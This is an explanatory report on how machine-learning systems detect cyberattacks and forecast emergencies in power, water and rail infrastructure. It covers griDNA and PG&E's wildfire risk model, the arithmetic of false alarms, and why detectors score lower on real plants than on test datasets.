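# AI for detecting cyberattacks and forecasting emergencies in critical infrastructure: how reliable it is and who answers for it

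## What do these systems do, and where are they used?

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water supply, pipelines and railways. Their operators use machine learning, software that learns its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them, to get two kinds of warning. A threat detector looks for signs of a cyberattack in network traffic, computer logs or process measurements. An emergency forecast estimates the probability or size of a future harmful event, such as a fire, flood, outage or equipment failure. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET at Georgetown University, notes that these sectors were already using tools for prediction and anomaly detection before the current interest in AI.

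### From sensor to decision

*Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes griDNA, a threat detector for power grids built by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. A computer small enough to sit beside the equipment reads the grid's frequency, voltage and current 60 times a second, along with network traffic, which arrives in irregular bursts. Software merges the two streams and passes them to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The team trains the autoencoder only on data from normal operation, so it rebuilds normal data well and unfamiliar data badly.

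The difference between the input and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, serves as an anomaly score, which measures how far current data depart from what the model learned as normal. When the score passes a threshold, the operator gets an alert. The software also computes the error separately for each measurement, which a Sandia researcher told Tech Briefs helps to distinguish a purely digital event from a physical fault or a combination of the two. For example, a flood of junk traffic disturbs the network readings, while falsified sensor data may disturb both network and physical readings. Devices on the same network share their alerts so that the operator can see whether the problem is local. The operator then decides how to respond.

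griDNA is a pilot. Tests at a solar farm in New Mexico began in summer 2024, according to T&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Research Team Develop AI Algorithms to Detect Physical Issues*. On its project page Sandia National Laboratories rates the technology at readiness level 6 on a nine-step scale, roughly a working prototype in realistic conditions, and is still looking for pilot sites and licensees. The laboratory's announcement gives no count of attacks caught or of false alarms.

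The emergency forecast is further along. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility for much of northern and central California, has to judge each day whether its power lines might start a wildfire. According to PG&E's *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026), a slide deck by its meteorologists, the company has installed 1,637 weather stations, which send in more than 200,000 observations a day. A weather model looks 129 hours ahead. Machine learning refines its output to cells of 0.7 square kilometres, and for every cell and every hour PG&E then multiplies three probabilities:

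P(catastrophic fire) = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage) × P(large fire, given an ignition)

The first factor, the chance of an outage, comes from a model trained on every hour since 2008, with inputs that include weather, tree height and pole age. To estimate the chance that an outage ignites a fire, PG&E adds inputs such as the dryness of dead grass and twigs. For the chance that the fire grows large, it adds the terrain and the type of fuel. If these chances were, hypothetically, 2%, 1% and 5%, multiplying them would give a one in 100,000 chance of a large fire for that cell and hour.

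PG&E has also applied the calculation to more than 30 years of past weather, to see which historical fires a given shutoff rule would have covered and how often it would have cut the power. Staff apply their own judgment at every event. On risky days, they can switch lines to settings that cut the current within a tenth of a second of a branch hitting the line. In the worst conditions, they can order a public safety power shutoff, which cuts the power before anything has gone wrong. PG&E's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* (2026) calls this a last resort.

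PG&E reports that its outage model, which supplies the first factor, scores 0.72 on a measure called AUROC, averaged over causes, and 0.84 for outages caused by vegetation. A score of 0.72 means that, given a random hour with an outage and a random hour without one, the model assigns the higher probability to the hour with the outage about 72% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. AUROC measures only ranking, and a model can rank well even if its probabilities are far off. Checking the probabilities requires measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, such as whether outages occur in 2% of the hours to which the model gives a 2% probability.

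### Operational technology

griDNA monitors operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical processes such as pumps, switches and signals. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as devices that detect or cause changes in the physical world. The guide's 2022 draft included transportation systems among its examples.

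A fault in OT can have physical effects, such as opening a valve, whereas a fault in office computing usually leads to a loss of data, money or time. Guidance published in 2025 by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, lists other differences that matter for AI. Much OT equipment is old and lacks standard data formats, and many devices use a manufacturer's own protocol. Operators keep plant networks separate from office networks. Control processes may also have strict timing requirements that an AI system, particularly one in a distant data centre, cannot meet.

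Learned detectors benefit from the regularity of OT traffic. A controller tends to exchange the same few messages with the same few devices all day, so an odd message stands out more than it would on an office network where staff browse the web. The survey *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) makes this argument, but adds that plants often change their processes for legitimate reasons, which makes false alarms hard to eliminate by tuning.

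Engineers use the Purdue model to sort the equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The joint guidance lists uses of AI for each level.

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training and for spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
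| 2 | Control screens and supervision of one process | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, stored process data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Office workflow, threat detection on plant and office data together |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. PG&E's fire forecast depends mainly on weather, fuel and terrain data, and its map runs on Amazon's cloud service. A delay of a few seconds does not harm an hourly forecast, but it could make the same cloud setup useless for a controller.

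### Counting errors

A false alarm signals an event that is not happening or, for a forecast, does not follow. A missed event is a real attack or emergency that produced no alarm. Three rates describe these errors, and they are easy to confuse because each is a share of a different total. The detection rate is the share of real events that the system flags. Some studies count moments within an attack instead of whole attacks, which can give a very different figure. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that the system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

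*Sherlock* (2025), a dataset built on a simulated power grid, reports counts from tests of five detectors against 18 attacks. The two percentages in the table were calculated for this report from those counts, treating each caught attack as one correct alarm.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Detection rate (attacks) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 16 | 2 | 33 | 89% | 33% |
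| GeCo | 15 | 3 | 94 | 83% | 14% |
| Seq2SeqNN | 7 | 11 | 10 | 39% | 41% |
| PASAD | 0 | 18 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Invariant | 0 | 18 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

SIMPLE and GeCo catch nearly the same number of attacks, but GeCo raises almost three times as many false alarms. PASAD and Invariant rarely raise false alarms but are useless for detecting attacks. All 33 of SIMPLE's false alarms came from harmless events on the grid, as did 30 of GeCo's. The test conditions were also favorable, because the researchers had first filtered out most readings affected by maintenance and switching, which a working grid produces all the time.

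The table omits the false-positive rate because calculating it requires the number of normal cases, which depends on how often the detector gives a verdict. If a detector judged the grid once a minute through a quiet week and raised 33 false alarms, its false-positive rate would be 33 out of 10,080, or about 0.3%. A supplier could advertise that 0.3% while an operator using the same product complained that two alarms in three were false.

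When a system forecasts a 5% chance of fire, no fire should follow 19 times out of 20, so the absence of a fire doesn't make the forecast wrong. False alarms and missed events arise only when someone sets a probability threshold and acts on it.

### Energy

Network monitoring in the power sector is well documented and increasingly compulsory. German law required operators of critical infrastructure to run attack-detection systems from 1 May 2023 that continuously and automatically evaluate data from live operation, according to a presentation at the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society, that quotes the law (2025). In the US, the energy regulator FERC approved a rule requiring certain grid operators to monitor traffic inside their own protected networks (*Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1*, 2025). The legal blog Inside Privacy puts the start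 of that requirement about three years off, with two more years for many operators.

Neither obligation proves that machine learning is in use. Under NERC's *CIP-015-1*, the American standard, a utility's evidence can include a baseline of normal communication or "other methods", along with records of how staff assessed an anomaly and whether they escalated it. A utility might therefore comply by using a list of fixed rules instead of machine learning.

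The same caution applies to two shared monitoring services. CISA's *CyberSentry Program* describes one that the US cybersecurity agency runs for infrastructure companies that volunteer. The service has found real problems, including an infection on a partner's operator screen, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA CyberSentry program works on national efforts to defend critical infrastructure networks*. But CISA's undated list of AI projects puts the service's machine-learning model for detecting anomalies on office and plant networks at the "Initiation" stage.

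Denmark's equivalent is SektorCERT, which the infrastructure companies founded themselves in 2020. Its members come from power, district heating, water and transport, according to *SektorCERT (DK)*, an entry in TF-CSIRT's directory of security teams. Its analysts compare sensor data from many companies and warn members. State of Green, which promotes Danish green industry, credits them with quickly detecting an attack on 22 energy companies in 2023. It is not clear from State of Green's account how much of the detection was done by machine learning and how much by analysts.

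PG&E is again the best-documented case of fire and outage forecasting, though the documentation comes from the company itself. The utility has used a fire potential index since 2015 and now bases it on machine learning, as its chief meteorologist explains in T&D World's *PG&E's Predictive Technology for Wildfire Prevention* (2023). PG&E updates the index with new weather forecasts several times a day and uses it to decide how field crews work, how sensitively line devices react and whether to shut off power. It also uses weather forecasts to plan winter storm staffing and to decide when to ask other utilities for help.

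Other projects are still plans. PG&E intends to use machine learning to assess the health of its equipment, so that crews can repair or replace parts before they fail. California's wildfire-safety regulator, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, approved the plan (*Energy Safety Issues Approval of Pacific Gas and Electric’s 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation*, 2026). Southern California Edison (2025) announced that it would use AI on camera feeds to assess fires in progress.

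### Water

Water utilities use sensors in the pipes to look for bursts and leaks. A burst lowers the pressure and raises the flow, and software compares both with the usual pattern for that hour and district. Utilities use the results to decide where to send a crew. Bentley Systems, an engineering software company, claims 80% accuracy for a system at Singapore's water agency, PUB, and says field crews have confirmed two leaks since 2024. The 80% appears to be the share of flagged anomalies that proved genuine, known as precision, which would not show how many leaks the system missed. Two confirmed leaks are also very few to judge by.

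Contamination detection works similarly but uses chlorine, acidity and conductivity readings instead of pressure. The utility must then decide whether to take samples, isolate part of the network or warn the public. A change in chlorine may also come from a switch in source water or a dirty sensor.

Attack detection in water plants is mostly at an earlier stage. iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, has developed two detectors that look for anomalies in industrial control systems. In December 2024 it hired the security company Ensign InfoSecurity to adapt them for water and wastewater plants (iTrust, 2025), but a year later it still described real-world deployment as an aspiration (iTrust, 2026). In Denmark, SektorCERT's sensors already monitor the internet traffic of water utilities, according to DK Havenergi's *Network of sensors to prevent cyberattacks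 on water utilities* (2025). Internet traffic shows less directly what the pumps are doing than the process data the Singapore project uses.

The security company Darktrace says in a press release that its AI contained a ransomware attack on a North American water organisation in May 2021. The company does not name the organisation, so outsiders cannot check what happened or what the software would have done unaided.

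### Transport

Railways have automated their alarms for decades, mostly with fixed rules. Infrared sensors beside the track measure the temperature of passing wheel bearings and set off an alarm above a set limit, so that the crew can stop and inspect the train. Seismometers along Japan's high-speed lines detect the first, weaker waves of an earthquake and trigger the brakes before the strong shaking arrives. Controllers use wind gauges and weather forecasts to decide when to impose speed limits or close a line. Measuring trains record the shape and surface of the track for maintenance planners.

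Machine learning is useful where a fixed limit ignores relevant information. A bearing that runs warmer on each trip may be failing long before it reaches the temperature limit, and a model can follow that trend across many detectors. Models can also check camera images of rails for cracks. In both cases, the usual decision is when to take a wagon or a stretch of track out of service, so a person has time to check the model's finding.

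### Monopoly and untested claims

Most of these operators face no competitor. Economists speak of a natural monopoly when one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than several could: for any split of the output into q₁ and q₂, the cost C(q₁ + q₂) is lower than C(q₁) + C(q₂). Pipes and wires fit the description because nearly all the expense comes before the first customer is connected, and a second set in the same street would double it. (The networks are the monopoly. Power stations and freight companies often do compete.)

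The operator of a power or water network chooses the warning system and its threshold, and every customer lives with the errors. A household that sits through needless power cuts, or whose water company fails to notice an intruder, cannot switch to a better company as it could in an ordinary market, so a regulator has to provide the pressure that competition would. In California, PG&E submits its wildfire plan for approval after a period of public comment and reports on its shutoff preparations before each fire season. An obvious weakness is that the regulator gets most of its information about a utility's models from the utility.

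Governments also make claims about what these systems can do. In March 2026 the Russian energy ministry said AI could automatically neutralise up to 80% of typical cyberattacks on the fuel and energy sector, leaving experts free for the difficult ones. The figure is a maximum, not an average, and comes from a presentation by the minister, Sergei Tsivilev. Interfax's report, *В Минэнерго считают, что ИИ может нейтрализовать до 80% типовых кибератак*, cites no test. Judging the figure would require knowing which attacks count as typical, how many the ministry tried, and how many legitimate commands the software blocked.

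The ministry also said that 58% of organisations in the sector used AI in 2024 and that about 70% would by the end of 2027. These figures cover AI of any kind and don't measure whether it stops attacks. Interfax's *Russian fuel, energy cos to undergo cyber defense exercises by 2035* (2026) reports that the ministry plans exercises with managed cyberattacks for 500 companies by 2035, following a pilot in Tatarstan. These exercises could provide better evidence if the ministry publishes the numerical results.

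### Four degrees of reliance

The word "automatically" is important in the Russian claim because how accurate a system must be depends on what people let it do. At the lowest degree of reliance, the system supplies information. PG&E's map, for example, shows outage probability as one layer among radar, lightning and station readings, and a meteorologist may ignore it. People rely more on an alarm, such as griDNA's alerts, because somebody has to stop and look. A recommendation names an action, such as replacing a generator part this month, and a person accepts or refuses it. With automatic action, the software or controller intervenes and people find out afterwards.

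CISA and ASD's ACSC mainly distinguish "passive" systems, which only advise, from "active" systems, which influence control directly. They suggest that operators run a passive system's advice through the procedure they already use for changes to the plant. They warn that a problem with an active system can grow before anyone notices it.

One model can influence different decisions to different degrees. PG&E's fire index informs work schedules, supports recommendations to shut off a line, and helps set the sensitivity of automatic devices that cut the current. Those devices act when they detect a fault on the line, not in response to the forecast. An error in the index does little harm if it only leads a crew to postpone some welding, but the same error can leave a town without power if it leads PG&E to shut off a line. Good results in scheduling are therefore weak evidence that the index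 is fit for shutoff decisions.

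## How is an alarm produced, and why can most alarms be false?

A threat detector can look for known attacks or for departures from normal behaviour. The first method, signature detection, compares network traffic, files or logs with patterns that security staff have written in advance. The second, anomaly detection, is the one griDNA uses. Axelsson described the trade-off between them in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Signature detection finds known attacks quickly, but someone has to keep the list of signatures current, and it cannot include an attack that nobody has seen. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, but a patient intruder may train the software to treat his activity as normal.

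Signature tools such as Suricata and Zeek, which inspect network traffic, often detect known attacks reliably, according to *A False Sense of Security?* (2022). They are less useful in OT because, as *IPAL* (2021) points out, attackers often design an industrial attack for a single target, so a signature from one plant may never match anything at another. An attacker can also send an allowed command at the wrong moment, such as an order to close a valve while a pump is running at full power.

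Machine-learning detectors still need examples to learn from. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) distinguishes supervised detectors, which need attack samples for training, from one-class detectors, which train only on normal data. Few plants have recorded attacks of their own, so one-class detectors are more practical for most operators.

### From readings to an alarm

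A process detector works on measurements such as flow, temperature and valve position. Its developers first record the plant in normal operation. A widely used research dataset comes from SWaT, a water treatment testbed in Singapore, which ran normally for seven days and then under attack for four. The recording has to cover every state the plant can be in, because a detector trained only on the most common state learns to flag the rarer ones. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, partly on data from a working test loop that circulates liquid sodium. To avoid this problem, he trained them on the whole record, but it contained no startup or shutdown, so they might well flag the next one.

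The developers then fit a model that predicts or reconstructs each reading, and the detector computes an error for each sensor, as griDNA does. The sodium loop has 143 channels (sensor readings and control signals), so the software has to combine 143 errors into one anomaly score at every moment. For several of his detectors, Blakely scaled each error by how much that channel usually varies, so that a noisy sensor could not dominate the score, and then averaged the 30 largest. Averaging all 143 would have lowered the score for an attack that affected only a few instruments.

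In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the highest score the model produced on validation data, which is data used to check the model. Another method is to choose the threshold that produces a false-alarm rate the operator has fixed in advance as tolerable, called an alarm budget. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

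### Four ways to model normal operation

Process engineers had established principal component analysis (PCA) as a monitoring method by the early 1990s. PCA finds the few directions along which readings usually vary together. For example, a hypothetical pump averages 1,000 revolutions a minute, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 100, and its flow averages 50 litres a second, with a standard deviation of 5. Speed and flow rise and fall together in normal data, so if we express both as standard deviations from their averages, every normal pair lies close to the line on which the two numbers are equal. PCA uses that line as its model and finds the point on it nearest to each new pair. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the pair and that point.

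| Speed and flow | In standard deviations | Nearest point on the line | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 and 55 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1,100 and 45 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| 1,300 and 65 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the middle row would trigger an alarm. Neither of its readings is unusual alone, but the pump has sped up while the flow has dropped, which could mean a blocked pipe or a falsified sensor reading. In the bottom row, both readings are far from average, but the error is still zero because the usual relation between them holds. Engineers therefore compute a second statistic, Hotelling's T², which measures how far a point has moved along the line from the average.

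An autoencoder, the kind of network griDNA uses, can learn straight-line relations and also curved ones, such as a flow that levels off as a valve opens. This flexibility can make its results less repeatable. Blakely's autoencoder, which compressed its input to four numbers, gave noticeably different results when retrained from a different random starting point, whereas PCA gave the same result every time.

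A forecasting network predicts the next reading from recent ones. Zhan and colleagues' model uses the last 15 time steps of data from 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves), along with counts of the network packets each one sent and received. It links devices that behave alike, predicts what each will do next, and uses the prediction error as the anomaly score. Forecasting suits processes in which the order of events matters. For example, a tank should start to fill once its inlet pump is on.

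Engineers can also write down physical limits themselves. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, used four kinds of rule:

- the flow into a tank should roughly match the change in its level;
- opening a valve should increase the flow;
- each sensor should stay within its operating range;
- no reading should change faster than a set rate.

Each rule gives a number for how badly the current readings break it, and the score is the largest such number in the last 30 time steps. The rules need no training data, but somebody has to write and check them. Each alarm comes with the name of the relation that failed. The threshold still depends on normal data from each plant, and for the same method it was 0.60 on one dataset and 0.25 on another.

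### Blind spots

Each scoring rule misses some attacks. Change-point detection, for example, looks for sudden changes, so it can miss a constant error. Suppose a thermometer reads 20.0, 20.2, 20.1 and 20.3 degrees. If an attacker adds 5 degrees to every reading, the sensor reports 25.0, 25.2, 25.1 and 25.3, but the differences between successive readings are still +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2. The readings jump only when the attack begins, and an attacker can avoid even that jump by adding the 5 degrees gradually.

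Blakely's change-point detector bases its anomaly score on the size of each change, the change in that change, and how much the readings have recently varied. A constant offset alters none of these, and on the attack that used one, the detector's AUROC on the real plant was 0.500, no better than random guessing. Its AUROC was even lower, between 0.440 and 0.447, for sensors frozen at a fixed value. A healthy sensor's readings always contain some noise, so frozen readings vary less than normal and get a lower anomaly score. PCA, which compares levels instead of changes, separated the frozen readings from normal ones perfectly.

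PCA can also miss an attack, because an attacker who moves related readings together can keep the reconstruction error at zero, as the bottom row of the table showed. A range limit misses anything that stays inside the range. Blakely's simple limit alarm never raised a false alarm, but it missed most kinds of attack until they were extreme. A forecasting network's predictions may drift along with slowly falsified readings, because each new prediction starts from readings that the attacker has already altered.

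Replay attacks are even harder to detect. The attacker records genuine readings and plays them back in place of live ones, so their levels and movements match those of a plant running normally. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, none of the detector families Blakely compared flagged more than a negligible share of the replayed moments.

An operator should therefore choose detectors that measure different quantities, even if one detector has the best average. An average over many attacks can hide an attack that the detector never catches.

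### The base-rate argument

Whatever the model, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how rare attacks are. Let b be the base rate, here the share of moments that fall within an attack. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those moments that the detector flags, and f the false-positive rate. Out of N decisions, bN fall within attacks and produce dbN correct flags. The other (1 − b)N are normal and produce f(1 − b)N false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision:

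precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

This formula is Bayes' rule. When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so false flags far outnumber correct ones unless f is about as small as b. It also applies to fire or flood warnings based on a probability threshold.

Axelsson applied the rule to intrusion detection. He imagined a small office network with 1,000,000 log records and two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, the share falls only to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but has a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. He concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false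 alarms, and less on how well it recognises attacks.

His inputs were assumptions, as he acknowledged, and two attempted intrusions a day is far too many for physical attacks on a plant. Suppose instead that a process detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, as Blakely's did when scoring every sample. That is 2,880 decisions a day, or 1,051,200 a year. Suppose also that the plant suffers one hour-long attack a year, and that the detector flags 90% of the 120 decisions made during it. For now, each flagged decision counts as a separate alarm.

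| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 3 | 29 |
| False alarms a year | 1,051 | 10,511 |
| Correct alarms a year | 108 | 108 |
| Precision | 9% | 1% |

A perfect detection rate would raise the share of correct alarms only from 9% to 10%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or roughly one false alarm every three and a half days.

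Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a useless measure here. Attacks occupy only 0.01% of the year, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. An operator also learns almost nothing when a detector raises no alarm, because an attack was already very unlikely.

The number of false alarms depends as much on how many decisions a detector makes as on its false-positive rate. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 2% for a detector that judges network connections. At one decision every 30 seconds, that rate would produce about 58 false alarms a day. The paper assumes 50,000 connections an hour, which would produce 1,000 false alarms an hour. It describes this as manageable for a security team because a rival method would produce 2,750. But 1,000 an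 hour is one every 3.6 seconds, which is too many for any team to investigate individually.

At the same false-positive rate, a detector that makes fewer decisions raises fewer false alarms. One of Blakely's forecasting networks evaluates a whole stretch of readings at once, so it makes only about one decision for every 20 that the other detectors make. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about one false alarm a week instead of three a day. An operator comparing two products therefore needs to know how often each one makes a decision.

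Field data fit the argument. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day in a working security operations centre, the team that reviews security alarms. Only 0.01% came from true attacks, or about two to 13 a day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, gives the same percentage but notes that it comes from a single large organisation.

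The remaining alerts were not all software mistakes. Another 27% came from failed attack attempts, and 49% from activity that matched a rule correctly but had a legitimate business reason. Precision is 0.01% if failed attempts count as false alarms and about 27% if they count as correct ones. An analyst who wants to see every probe and a plant manager who wants to know only about real break-ins could therefore rate the detector very differently based on the same day's alerts.

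### How far the argument holds

The calculation assumes that every flagged moment reaches the operator separately, that there is only one detector, and that the base rate never changes, though any of these assumptions may be false.

Most systems would group neighbouring flags, so the 108 correct flags in the example would reach the operator as a single alarm. If the 1,051 false flags are scattered through the year, grouping merges none of them, and only about one alarm in 1,050 is correct, which is worse than the 9% in the table. If the false flags arrive in runs of 20, they make about 53 alarms, or one a week, which greatly reduces the operator's workload, although most alarms are still false.

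Discarding short runs of flags helps more, but false flags usually aren't independent of each other, which limits the benefit. A miscalibrated sensor or a day of maintenance can produce wrong readings for hours, and those runs are too long to be discarded. If false flags were independent, two in a row would be a one-in-a-million event at a rate of 0.1%, and the plant would have about one such false alarm a year.

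Kampourakis and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on HAI, a dataset from an industrial testbed. They merged flags separated by short gaps and dropped brief events, applying the same filtering to three detectors. Across the five HAI files, the rule-based detector raised 20 false alarms. (The paper's summary gives four, which is the average per file.) An isolation forest, which scores readings by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, raised 328, and an autoencoder raised 723, so filtering alone did not solve the problem. But the rule-based detector caught only 57% of attacks on average, against 98% and 100% for the other two, and took an average of 77 time steps to react, which Kampourakis and colleagues attribute to its requirement for sustained evidence. Its advantage in false alarms did not carry over to BATADAL, a dataset modelled on a water distribution network,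 where it raised 21 and the autoencoder only two, while each caught 60% of the attacks.

Combining independent sources can help far more. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, which is 0.9/0.001, or 900, in the example. The odds start at about 1 to 8,760, and one flag raises them to about 1 to 10. If a second detector with the same error rates watches something unrelated, such as network traffic instead of pump readings, its flag multiplies the odds by another 900, to about 92 to 1 in favour of an attack. That is a precision of 99%. Requiring both flags would catch 81% of the moments in the attack instead of 90%, which seems a small loss.

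The assumption that the two detectors' false flags are unrelated is weak, because switching a pump for maintenance disturbs both the process readings and the network traffic. If one in ten of the first detector's false flags coincided with a false flag from the second, there would be about 105 joint false alarms a year, and precision would fall from 99% to 48%.

Combining detectors to cover each other's blind spots adds false alarms, because the operator has to act when any one of them fires. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) combined 12 detectors of unfamiliar network traffic, each tuned to a false-positive rate of 5%, and flagged a connection if any one of them did. The combination caught nearly all the unknown attacks, but the false-positive rate rose to 36%. Twelve fully independent detectors would have reached 46%, so their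 false alarms overlapped only partly. Requiring the detectors to agree would have reduced false alarms, but would also have discarded every attack that only one of them could detect.

The base rate can also change. Suppose SektorCERT, the Danish monitoring centre, warns a water company that someone is attacking its neighbours, and the company puts the chance of an hour-long attack on its own plant that day at 10%. It should then expect an average of 10.8 correct flags that day (a tenth of 108) and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 2.9 false ones. About 79% of flags would be correct, compared with 9% on an ordinary day. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, 27% would be correct. The same alarm from the same detector can therefore justify different responses on different days. However, the reason for raising the estimate must be evidence other than the flag itself, or the operator would be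 counting the same flag twice.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that on office networks, acting on every alarm is costly because so many are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector worthless. It proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative. At a plant, waiting also gives an attacker more time with the equipment, so the right delay depends on how quickly the process could become dangerous.

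### What a 3.07% false-positive rate means

Published results look different after this conversion. Zhan and colleagues compared their forecasting network with nine others on the SWaT data. Theirs had the lowest false-positive rate, 3.07%, while the others ranged from 10.70% to 13.57%. The researchers describe their model as accurate and reliable for real-world use.

The number of false alarms at this rate depends on the sampling interval, which is unclear in the paper. The text says the testbed recorded a reading every second. At 86,400 decisions a day, 3.07% gives about 2,650 false flags on a normal day. But the paper lists only 34,201 test rows for four days of data, which implies that the researchers reduced the data to about one row every ten seconds. That would give about 265 false flags a day, or one every five and a half minutes. Grouping would merge some of these flags, but the paper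 doesn't show how they are distributed.

The paper also reports a precision of 84.65%, but this depends on the test's unusually high base rate, with attacks taking up 16.61% of the rows. Bayes' rule gives almost exactly the same precision from that base rate, the model's per-moment detection rate of 85.12% and its false-positive rate of 3.07%. If attacks took up one hour a year and the other two rates stayed the same, the precision would be about 0.3%. The model might still be useful as one source among several, but an operator could not send someone to check each of its flags.

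A threshold that produces no false alarms on past data can still produce them later. Zhan and colleagues set theirs at the highest score in their validation data, so no validation reading could exceed it. If that data came from normal operation, as the training data did, the false-positive rate there was zero. On the test days, a few days later in the same plant, 3.07% of the normal rows exceeded the threshold. The plant may not have settled fully between attacks, or its normal behaviour may have shifted since the first week.

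## Do attack detectors work as well in real plants as in tests?

Attack detectors usually work less well in real plants than in tests, according to the few studies that have run the same detectors on a simulator and on real equipment. Most detectors scored much lower on the real equipment, and the best one in simulation was often mediocre there. The way researchers stage attacks and count results also inflates test scores.

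### The public test data

Most published results for process detectors come from a few public datasets. Zhan and colleagues, for example, used SWaT, the Singapore testbed, a small working plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. The 2015 dataset contains 41 deliberate attacks in four days (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026, *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*). Some altered the process only slightly, while others forced pumps and valves into the wrong state.

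WADI is a testbed for water distribution, and HAI combines industrial control hardware with a simulation. Blakely points out that the operators of all three testbeds attacked equipment they had built for the purpose. So they could label every attack precisely, but they packed the attacks closely together. Attacks take up about 12% of the SWaT data that Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues used in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). The share is about 7% for WADI and 2% for HAI in the data that Shi, Xiang and colleagues used in *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026). At a real plant, the share would be close to zero.

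The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that has been a standard test for about three decades, but it contains faults rather than attacks. The version that Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) used in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* has 53 variables and 20 types of fault, with 500 simulated runs of each. In *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues explain that these data are easier for detectors than real data because the readings come from a fixed set of physical equations with some artificial noise added. A real plant also has worn valves, changes in the weather and operators whose methods differ between shifts.

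Researchers often use labelled attacks to choose the threshold, which also raises scores. In their main comparison, Koistinen and colleagues chose the threshold for each model that gave the best result on the labelled test data. An operator with no recorded attacks cannot do this. In most of their tests, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so a detector might train on one second of normal operation and be tested on the next, which is much easier than judging data from a month later.

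### How the scoring misleads

The most common score is F1, which combines precision and the detection rate for moments:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. But because it is calculated from individual moments, a long attack affects it far more than a short one. Shi and colleagues report that one of the SWaT attacks lasted about ten hours. With one reading every ten seconds, that is about 3,600 of the 5,493 attack moments in one version of their data, or about two-thirds. Koistinen and colleagues put the largest attack's share at more than 40%. With either figure, a detector can get a respectable F1 by catching that attack and missing nearly all the others.

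Koistinen and colleagues tested for this by also counting how many of the 41 attacks each model caught.

| Model and threshold | F1 | False-positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, threshold with the best F1 | 0.72 | 0.3% | 5 |
| Their own network, threshold with the best F1 | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 |
| Their own network, threshold set on normal data | 0.03 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Support vector machine, threshold with the best F1 | 0.24 | 86% | 33 |

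The autoencoder's F1 is almost as high as that of the researchers' own network, although the autoencoder caught only a third as many attacks. The third row uses the same network as the second, but the alarm responds to a sudden rise in the anomaly score instead of a high level. The alarm typically sounds at the start of an attack and then stops. That may be all an operator needs, but F1 counts every later moment of the attack as missed.

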